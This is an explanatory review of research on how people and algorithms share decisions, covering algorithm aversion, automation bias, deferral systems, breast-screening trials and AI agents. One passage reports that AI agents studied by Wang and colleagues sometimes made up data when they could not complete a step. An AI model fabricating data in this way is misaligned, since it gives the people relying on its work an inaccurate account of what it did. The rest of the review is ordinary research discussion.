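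Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better than the person, yet as a group they were among the least likely to bet on it. The result also held in a task where people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions.

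In all four studies that tested this, people lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one. But losing confidence in the model was not in itself a mistake. The table shows how often people in the first study thought each set of predictions would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The last column is calculated from the average winnings.

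| Predictions by | Estimate, no results seen | Estimate, both sets of results seen | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| The participant | 37% | 32% | 14% |

People who had seen no results greatly overestimated the model's performance, and watching the model made their estimates more accurate. They also overestimated their own performance, but practice corrected that less. Even people who had seen both sets of results rated the model slightly higher than the person on average. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people bet on the model only when they were more confident in it than in the person. When they were equally confident in both, they usually chose the person.

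Participants also believed that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief didn't justify relying on themselves here, because they got no feedback during the ten paid predictions. It would be a better reason in a real job, where someone might improve over the years while a formula stays the same.

### The same advice with a different label

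Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received a piece of advice and then gave a final answer. The advice was always the average of many earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming either from other people or from an algorithm. They measured how far each person moved towards it:

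weight on advice = (final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

If someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes her answer to 156, she has given the advice a weight of 6/13, or 0.46. In each of the first three experiments, people gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

| Task | "From an algorithm" | "From other people" |
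|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone will like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment, to forecast the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

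People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that an algorithm had based it on 314 people's estimates. People gave the stranger's guess a weight of 0.24, when it deserved about as much as their own, or 0.5. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34, but an average of 314 guesses deserves nearly all the weight. They therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by more than the stranger's.

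### What reconciles the two results

The participants who favoured algorithms had not seen the algorithm make any errors. In the 2015 studies, participants who had seen no errors either preferred the model or were about evenly split, so the two sets of results are consistent for people who haven't seen an algorithm's record. But seeing errors doesn't always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer system's arguments on logic problems after seeing it make mistakes.

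People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment rather than someone else's. Logg and colleagues reused one of the 2015 tasks, in which people estimate how a US state ranks by number of airline passengers, and gave participants no information about past accuracy. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself. In one of the 2015 studies, when a less accurate prediction could still win money, people felt more confident in their own predictions but no less confident in the model's, and fewer chose the model.

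Expertise may make people less willing to take any advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 U.S. national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. But the accuracy scores rest on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that then happened. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these professionals resisted advice than that resisting advice generally makes experts less accurate.

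People also treat some tasks as unsuitable for algorithms. In studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a review that pooled 163 studies, suggests more generally that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer the person. This would explain why someone might accept a computer's sales forecast but not its choice of treatment for her illness.

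Language models' errors are harder to notice because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A user who rarely checks the answers may never see the model make a mistake, which is what put people off the model in the 2015 studies.

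### The learning trap

People in those studies saw the true result for every practice case. In many jobs, though, whether anyone finds out the truth depends on the decision. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who decides whether each patient needs a biopsy, using her own opinion and a machine's. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, and she revises her view of it only after a biopsy, which shows whether it was right.

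Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The better of two machines would flag 90 of the patients with cancer and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The worse machine would flag 80 with cancer and 180 who are healthy. A doctor is more accurate than the worse machine but less accurate than the better one. She has the better machine and, for now, trusts it enough to order a biopsy for every patient it flags and no one else.

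About half of the biopsies find cancer. Each cancer found is slight evidence that the machine is the better one, because the better machine is 90/80, or 1.125, times as likely as the worse one to flag a patient with cancer. But the better machine is only half as likely to raise a false alarm, so each false alarm is much stronger evidence that the machine is the worse one. After five cancers and five false alarms, the evidence favours that wrong conclusion by about 18 to 1.

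She has left out the patients the machine did not flag, about 46 for every ten it did. A worse machine would have flagged more people, so the fact that it did not flag these 46 is evidence that it is the better one. Counting them would shift the odds to about 6 to 1 in its favour, but she never tests these patients, so in the model they don't affect her opinion.

As her trust falls, she starts to rely on her own judgment and orders biopsies for the patients who worry her, whatever the machine recommends. The machine would have cleared some of these patients, so she now sees whether it is right when it clears patients as well as when it flags them. The better machine does well on this fairer test, so her trust recovers. She goes back to following its flags, and the false alarms lower her trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends if the share of patients who need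 treatment is low enough, which means below about 40% with the numbers above.

She can also make the opposite mistake and trust a machine that is worse than she is. If most patients have the disease, most of the machine's alarms will be right simply because the disease is common. With the same numbers, once more than about 60% of patients have the disease, she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is, depending partly on chance.

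ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, presented the result as an alternative to the idea that people override machines because they inherently mistrust them. The doctor in the model has no prejudice against machines. But the result is a proof about an imagined doctor, and nobody has shown that real doctors ignore the cases they don't test. A doctor could avoid the problem by noticing how seldom the machine raised the alarm, or if her hospital followed up untreated patients and told her which of them later fell ill.

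A sales planner is less likely to fall into the trap than a bail judge, because the planner sees the result for every product. More experience with the algorithm would not get the judge or the doctor out of it. The court or hospital would have to collect outcomes that it can't observe from its ordinary decisions.

### The price of letting people adjust

If people dislike an algorithm because they can't intervene when it seems wrong, giving them some control might make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and told them all that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could change each prediction by up to ten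 percentiles.

In another experiment, people were more likely to use a model if they could change its predictions, but how much they could change them hardly mattered. When they could not change the predictions, 47% used the model. The share was 71% when they could move predictions by up to ten percentiles, 71% with a limit of five and 68% with a limit of two. People who used the model also changed its predictions by less than the limit allowed.

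Another experiment with 818 people showed how adjustment affected accuracy. Participants made ten predictions using a method the researchers assigned, then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| The model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model, with changes of any size | 20.3 |
| Own predictions, without the model | 24.5 |

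Small changes did no measurable harm, while unlimited changes erased about a third of the model's advantage over unaided people. Since participants picked their own method, those who wanted more freedom may also have been worse forecasters. But the researchers had randomly offered some participants the option of limited changes and others the option of unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

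Whether control is worth its price depends on how many people would otherwise refuse the algorithm. Let m be the error of the unchanged algorithm, a its error after people adjust it, and h the error of people working without it. If the right to adjust raises the share of users from u to v, average error falls when

v(h − a) > u(h − m).

With the shares from the first experiment and the errors in the table, the right side is 0.32 × (24.5 − 18.2), or about 2.0 percentiles. Letting people adjust the model's predictions would therefore lower the average error, compared with most people refusing to use the model, as long as the adjusted predictions were off by less than about 21.8 percentiles. That is 3.6 percentiles more than the model's own error. The calculation mixes two experiments, so it only illustrates the size of the trade-off.

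It also assumes that people may refuse the algorithm. If an employer can simply require it, u is already 1, and adjustment helps only if it makes the predictions more accurate. People in these experiments had the same facts as the model, so they had little reason to make large changes. But a sales planner who knows that a big customer has just cancelled an order may need to cut a forecast by half, and a tight limit would stop her. At the companies Fildes and colleagues studied, large changes generally helped most.

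*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them slightly more likely to choose the algorithm but made their decisions less accurate overall. In the online experiment, 292 people chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share rose by seven percentage points when they could monitor and adjust the recommendation. However, they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

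In this experiment, using the algorithm more could not have improved accuracy, because the alternative was a person's recommendation that was just as accurate. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether the benefits of adjustment outweigh its drawbacks, but it can help show whether people correct the right cases. A monitor's main job is to catch the worst errors, but these monitors more often changed recommendations that needed less correction. Perhaps the cases that were hardest for the algorithm were also hard for the monitors, so they had no better answer to offer.

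### Bad advice and reduced effort

An incorrect recommendation can lead people to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds.

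Doctors can make the same mistake with a language model. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those whose advice had no such errors. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, so general training did not remove the risk. But the errors affected half the cases, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, so the trial is better evidence of what happens when advice is wrong than of how much harm a real system would do.

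People may also follow advice because checking it takes effort. Checking 100 cases can catch up to 25 errors if the algorithm is wrong on 25 of them, and at most five if it is wrong on five, so a reviewer might reasonably spend less time checking the more accurate algorithm. However, she may cut her effort by more than the improvement justifies, and more errors may then remain than with a less accurate algorithm. For example, if she catches 60% of the errors of an algorithm that is wrong on 25 cases, ten remain, but if she catches only 20% of the errors of one that is wrong on 15, 12 remain.

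Dell'Acqua tested this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He gave some recruiters AI recommendations and randomly varied how good these were. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and more often simply picked the candidate the AI recommended. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who presumably had the most to contribute when they paid attention.

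Dell'Acqua assigned the AI's quality at random, so differences between the recruiters are an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't mean an employer should buy a worse algorithm. The recruiters could relax because their approval was still the last step. If the better AI is accurate enough on its own, the employer could let it decide the cases where the recruiters' checking adds nothing and ask them to concentrate on the rest.

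### Skill after routine use

Someone who stops practising a task may also become worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

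Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they had come to depend on the AI to direct their attention, they might have searched less carefully when it was off. They could have done so without losing the ability to find adenomas, and a lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Critics of the study replied that other things had changed as well. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months. The objection is strengthened by the study's finding that even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. If the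 AI helped at all, either the loss of skill outweighed its help or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had lowered the rate.

After the AI arrived, the centres used the date of each examination to decide whether to use it. This makes the examinations with and without AI fairly comparable with each other, but not with those of earlier patients. A stronger test would introduce the AI at some randomly chosen centres, then have doctors at all the centres work without it for a time.

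### When a cure for one failure worsens the other

The simplest way to stop people rejecting good advice is to persuade them to accept more advice. For example, the radiologist in the section on theory disagrees with the algorithm on 230 of 1,000 images. The algorithm is right on 150 of these and she is right on 80. If she follows the algorithm on half of each group, she gets 815 of the 1,000 images right. If a training course persuades her to follow it on nine-tenths of each group, she gets 843 right but corrects only eight of its errors, down from 40.

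The hospital has gained accuracy but lost most of its protection against the algorithm's mistakes. That might be a good tradeoff while the algorithm works well. If a new scanner made the algorithm less accurate than she is, the habit she learned would become harmful.

Dietvorst and colleagues observed in 2015 that people should be more willing to use algorithms if they don't see them err. A company could therefore increase use of a system by hiding its mistakes, but its staff would then have less chance to learn where the system fails. Showing staff the mistakes would help them watch for errors, but it might also lead some to abandon a system that outperforms them.

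Experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that asking people for their own answer first may protect them from bad advice. But people who have committed to an answer may also keep it when the advice is right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A hospital could also preserve doctors' skill by switching the AI off on some days, but patients who would have benefited from it on those days would be worse off.

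The conflict goes away only if people become better at telling good advice from bad. If the radiologist followed the algorithm in 70% of the disagreements where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong, she would get 861 images right, compared with the algorithm's 850. She would do this while following its advice less often than she did after the training course. To teach her to tell the difference, the hospital would need images with confirmed diagnoses, including some that the algorithm had cleared. It would also have to tell her both when she was wrong to override the algorithm and when she was wrong to agree with it.

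## Tests of giving whole cases or subtasks to one party

When a hospital gives each image to either an algorithm or a radiologist, nobody has to judge whether the algorithm's advice is sound. Researchers have rarely tested this arrangement. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only three of the 106 experiments fixed in advance which subtasks people would do and which the algorithm would do. The four effect sizes from those three experiments had an average g for synergy of 0.22 (95% interval −0.42 to 0.87). The other experiments averaged −0.24, but with so few fixed divisions to compare, the difference was not statistically significant.

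| Task | What the person did | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physical therapy patients | corrected the AI's analysis before it gave its assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | classified the images the AI passed on | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts | edited the AI's draft | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

In the first experiment, by Lee and colleagues (2021), therapists gave feedback on individual features of a patient's case, and the system combined the features into an assessment. Dawes had recommended a similar division of work between people and formulas. In the second, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), a model learned to classify images and to estimate how well people would classify them. It kept the images for which its confidence in its own classification was higher than its estimate for people.

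In an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), an AI wrote first drafts of summaries and people edited them. The AI was the weaker writer, and editing closed most of the gap but not all of it, so the edited summaries were worse than those people wrote without the AI. Fixing the division of work in advance therefore doesn't help if the designer gives a subtask to the wrong party.

### Training a system to defer

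To learn when to defer, a system needs past cases that include the data the algorithm will see, the correct answer, and the answer a person gave. Mozannar and Sontag train a single neural network both to answer the question and to decide whether to defer. For a chest image, the network divides a total of 1 among "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "pass to the radiologist", and the system takes the option with the largest share.

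During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce a penalty on the past cases. If p is the share on the correct answer and d is the share on deferral, the penalty for one case is

−log p − h log d,

where h is 1 if the radiologist was right about that case and 0 if she was wrong. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the network puts 0.5 on "pneumonia", 0.2 on "no pneumonia" and 0.3 on deferral. The penalty is 0.69 if the radiologist was wrong and 1.90 if she was right. When she was right, the network can lower the penalty by moving some of the 0.2 to deferral. Over many cases, deferral gains a large share on the kinds of image she usually reads correctly.

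Mozannar and Sontag proved that the shares that minimise the average penalty lead to the same decisions as the ideal deferral rule. Suppose a group of patients have images that look alike to the network, 80% of them have pneumonia, and the radiologist is right about 90% of them. The options "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" then have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. Dividing each by their sum, 1.9, gives shares of 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so the system defers because that option has the largest share. If the radiologist were right about only 70%, "pneumonia" would have the largest share and the system would give that answer itself.

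A simpler method separately trains one model to answer and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compares their confidence. Training the two together, as Mozannar and Sontag's system does, helps most when data are scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, their system was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% for the simpler method. With all 50,000 images, its advantage averaged about one percentage point.

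A designer can also train the network with less weight on the cases that the radiologist gets right. This makes good use of a small network, but the hospital then depends more on the radiologist. If the radiologist leaves, the network can't take over the cases it never learned to read.

Human answers are usually the most expensive part of the training data. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images and only the correct answers for another 50,000. They used the smaller set to train a model that predicts when people make mistakes, applied it to the other 50,000, and trained the deferral system on all the images. The system got 96.3% of new images right, compared with 95.2% for a simulated average person. It passed 48% of the images to people, so the main benefit was roughly halving their work.

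Organisations may have trouble getting suitable records from their ordinary work. If radiologists have been seeing an algorithm's advice, their recorded answers don't show how well they read images without it. In a bail court, many cases have no known correct answer because of the selective-labels problem.

Most of the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's tests were also simulated. In one test, the expert recognised some classes of object perfectly and guessed at the rest, so the system had an unusually clear pattern to learn. A real radiologist's strengths are probably harder to predict from the image.

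A deferral system can also treat groups less equally than either the person or the algorithm does alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on detecting offensive tweets, comparing false-alarm rates for tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The rate for African-American English was 3 percentage points higher with a simulated person and 23 points higher with the algorithm. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points. An organisation therefore has to check error rates for the whole system, even if it has already checked the person and the algorithm separately.

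### When people or cases change

The training method assumes that a person's skill stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system that learned the radiologists' average accuracy would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many later.

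Mou and colleagues built a system that also takes account of how far a session has gone and whether the person was right on recent deferred cases. They tested it on simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people who labelled images. Compared with the standard system, it raised the share of images labelled correctly from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

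Most of the improvement came from learning in advance when each person tended to get worse. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timetable that sends radiologists fewer cases late in a shift. Feedback matters more on unusual days, such as when a radiologist has slept badly and starts making mistakes early.

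The system receives a person's answers only on the cases it defers to them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it has no data showing when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to her to check, which lowers accuracy somewhat if she is still tired. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which both the experts' skill and their availability change over time.

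These methods have not been tried with real clinicians. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist's working week and exaggerated the effect of fatigue so they could tell the methods apart. They also warn that an employer could use the records of workers' mistakes to monitor them.

A change in the cases may be harder to notice when the algorithm handles some of them alone. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner whose images reduce the algorithm's accuracy but not its confidence. The algorithm will handle images that it should now pass to a radiologist, and no radiologist will look at them. If the algorithm only gave advice, the radiologist would see every image and might notice that the recommendations had become strange.

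### Who should choose the cases

Either the algorithm or the person can decide which cases to hand to the other. A radiologist, for example, could read the images first and pass the ones she finds difficult to an algorithm. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared the two arrangements in image-classification experiments where the AI was more accurate than people. When the AI passed images to people, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the people were relatively poor at the task. The two together did not achieve this gain when people passed images to the AI.

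Participants were willing to delegate to the AI and tried to follow a sensible strategy, so distrust did not explain the failure. But they were bad at judging which images they could classify correctly, which fits Green and Chen's finding that people's confidence did not track their accuracy.

The result is a reason to let the algorithm make the first division when both parties see the same image. It is weaker evidence for cases where people have private information, because the algorithm can't use that information when it sorts the images. A hospital could still let a doctor who knows a decisive fact claim a case, but it would have to check how often doctors were right to do so.

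### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so giving even some of that work to an AI could save a lot of time. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC uses the scores from an existing AI model and doesn't analyse the mammogram itself. It uses past cases to find the scores at which the AI's opinion is more reliable than the clinicians', and accepts the AI's opinion only at those scores.

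On records from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading while missing the same share of cancers. It would also have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But the researchers calculated these results from past readings, and no radiologist worked with the system.

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women, tested a more cautious division in practice, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and an AI system determined only whether a second one did. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

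*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

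| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with standard reading. The interval-cancer result is less certain, because the rate with AI could plausibly have been between 35% lower and 18% higher. The researchers aimed to show that it was not more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that test.

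Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Later screening rounds should help show how many of the extra cancers needed treatment.

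The MASAI trial can't separate the effect of choosing which mammograms get a second reader from the effect of marking suspicious areas, and it had no group in which the AI decided alone. It is strong evidence for replacing many second readings, but it gives no direct support for removing the first reader, as CoDoC would for some women. The X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also favoured letting an AI decide some cases alone, but that result was also a calculation.

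### Solving part of a problem, or limiting the options

Deferral systems usually treat each case separately, but in matching tasks one decision limits others. If one patient gets the ten o'clock appointment, another can't have it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called CoMatch for such problems. An algorithm estimates how likely each patient is to attend each appointment. It then makes up to a fixed number of matches, choosing the set with the highest total of these estimates, and leaves the remaining patients and appointments to a person.

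In the experiment, 800 online participants had two minutes per task to assign up to 20 fictional patients to ten time slots with two places each. A grid of lighter and darker squares showed them a better estimate of each patient's chance of attending than the algorithm had. The researchers varied how many patients the algorithm had already placed. Results were best when it placed two patients and left 18 to the participant.

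CoMatch finds the best number by trial and error, favouring numbers that have worked well or that it has seldom tried. Its options include leaving everything to the person or everything to the algorithm, so the best setting can't be worse on average than either alone. But this guarantee holds for any pair of parties and doesn't mean that a mixture will be better than both. The most accurate 40% of participants did best when the algorithm placed no patients, and the middle 20% did best when it placed five.

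The benefit for the whole group may have come largely from the time limit. If participants ran out of time, the researchers filled the remaining places at random, so having two fewer patients to place would have helped slower people finish. The participants' advantage was also artificial, because their better information was already in the computer as numbers. A real clinic with such numbers should give them to the algorithm, which can find the best match exactly. CoMatch makes more sense when the person knows things that are hard to enter as data, such as which patient depends on a neighbour for a lift.

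In another approach, the AI rules out poor options and the person chooses among the rest. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning square. An AI trained on the game scores every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only squares whose scores are close enough to the best score.

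The designer sets a limit on how much the player's choice can differ from the AI's. With a limit of 0, the player has to make the AI's choice, apart from near ties, and with a limit of 1 she can choose any burning square. The best limit was around 0.1, at which players did 29.65% better than people who played without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counts squares lost to fire, so the first figure means roughly 30% fewer squares lost.

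This is synergy, even though the AI was far better than unaided people, and in such cases people who get advice from an AI usually do worse than the AI alone. The AI prevented the worst mistakes by removing those options, but players could still improve on its first choice. The gain over the AI is small and may be slightly overestimated, because the researchers picked the best of many limits using the same games. A fairer test would use new players and a limit chosen in advance.

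In the game, the AI had all the relevant information, so missing facts rarely caused it to leave the right square off its shortlist. A doctor might know about an allergy that the AI didn't, and that made every treatment on its shortlist dangerous. Straitouri and colleagues' players had to choose from the shortlist. A hospital would need to let doctors choose other treatments, and would then have to deal with unnecessary overrides again.

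### Dividing open-ended work

Tasks like writing a report or planning a product don't come as many similar cases, so it is harder to learn from past answers who should do what. In the best-known early experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic work and let some use GPT-4 while others had no AI.

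On tasks about developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. On another task, which involved analysing a business problem using a spreadsheet and interviews, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers used the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what the AI could and could not do.

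The consultants decided how to use the model, so the experiment did not test a fixed division of work. It did show that people could not reliably tell from a task's apparent difficulty whether to give it to GPT-4. The researchers chose the business problem because they expected the model to get it wrong. A manager who still keeps such problems away from AI because of this result is relying on a test of a model from 2023.

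Language-model agents can now carry out many steps by themselves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared them with people, step by step, on tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents finished 88% faster and cost over 90% less, but their work was worse. They tried to solve almost everything by writing code, even visual design, and sometimes made up data when they could not complete a step.

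Wang and colleagues suggest giving agents the steps that a program can easily do and leaving the others to people. An agent might clean a large table of figures while an analyst reads the scanned receipts behind it. If the agent's step costs $1 and a person's costs $10, a company saves money as long as checking and repairs average less than $9. But made-up figures can look real, so the analyst may need to go back to the receipts to find them, which could take as long as doing the work herself.

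Tang and colleagues compared their system, in which a language model leads the work and calls on the person, with a condition in which the person led and asked the model for help. Both conditions used GPT-4o, the same tools and the same time limit. Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 wrote story outlines. Everyone did their task once under each condition.

Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the model led and 72.7% when the person led. An automatic grader scored the stories at 68.4 when the model led and 58.6 when the person led, and human raters also preferred the model-led stories. People reported less mental effort on the stories when the model led, but the difference in effort was not statistically significant for the travel plans.

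Planning a trip on a budget involves keeping track of many rules, which a model can do while the traveller decides what she wants. But the model that led also had detailed instructions on how to guide and encourage people, so better questions may explain part of the gain. Tang and colleagues reported only the statistically significant results, so the overall pattern may look more consistent than it was. The experiment didn't test people or the model working alone, so it compares two ways of working together and can't show whether either produced synergy.

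Some participants also felt carried along by the model. Tang and colleagues propose adding points where people can stop and change direction. This would bring back some of the coordination work that the design had removed, but it might be worthwhile when people want the story to feel like their own.

### When the division goes out of date

In 2025, OpenAI tested models on work from 44 occupations, as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in *GDPval*. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good or better in just under half of the comparisons. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that a new model scored about 71%. The tasks came with clear instructions and the score is an average, so it doesn't show that a model could take over 71% of anyone's job. But a company that had divided its work based on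 the first result would already have had reason to review that division.

Improving the algorithm can turn a good division of work into a bad one. Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 images into three types and measures how many the radiologist and the algorithm each read correctly.

| Type of image | Number | Radiologist | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 480 | 490 | 495 |
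| Faint shadow | 300 | 264 | 240 | 273 |
| Blurred | 200 | 144 | 120 | 140 |

With the old algorithm, the hospital should give the clear images to the algorithm and the rest to the radiologist. Together they get 898 right, compared with 888 for the radiologist alone and 850 for the algorithm alone. If the hospital switches to the new algorithm but keeps this division, the total rises to 903. But the new algorithm would get 908 right by itself, so the division no longer produces synergy and is less accurate than the algorithm alone. Moving the faint shadows to the algorithm raises the total to 912 and leaves the radiologist with 200 images instead of 500.

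To notice such a change, the hospital needs to know how each party would do on the other's cases. Testing the algorithm is easy, because it can read every image it passes on and store its answer where the radiologist won't see it. To test the radiologists, the hospital has to have them read a random sample of the images that the algorithm normally keeps, without seeing its answer. Someone then has to establish the correct answer for every image in the sample, because following up only the images on which the two disagreed would miss the errors they shared.

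Small samples can detect only large changes. Suppose the algorithm normally gets 1% of its images wrong, and the hospital checks 200 of them each month. The hospital should expect about two errors, and if it investigates whenever it finds five or more, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the error rate triples to 3%, the check has about a 71% chance of catching the problem in a given month. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for much longer, so the hospital might check more images after it buys a scanner or updates the software.

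Because a new division of work also changes the radiologist's job, the hospital should test it in practice. It can use the new division on randomly chosen days and the old one on the rest, then compare errors and reading time across all the images. It should keep the old division available until it has the results, because a radiologist who has read no faint shadows for a year may no longer be ready to take back 300 of them.

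## Legal requirements for a human decision-maker

Even where tests favour letting an algorithm decide some cases alone, the law may require a person to take part. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

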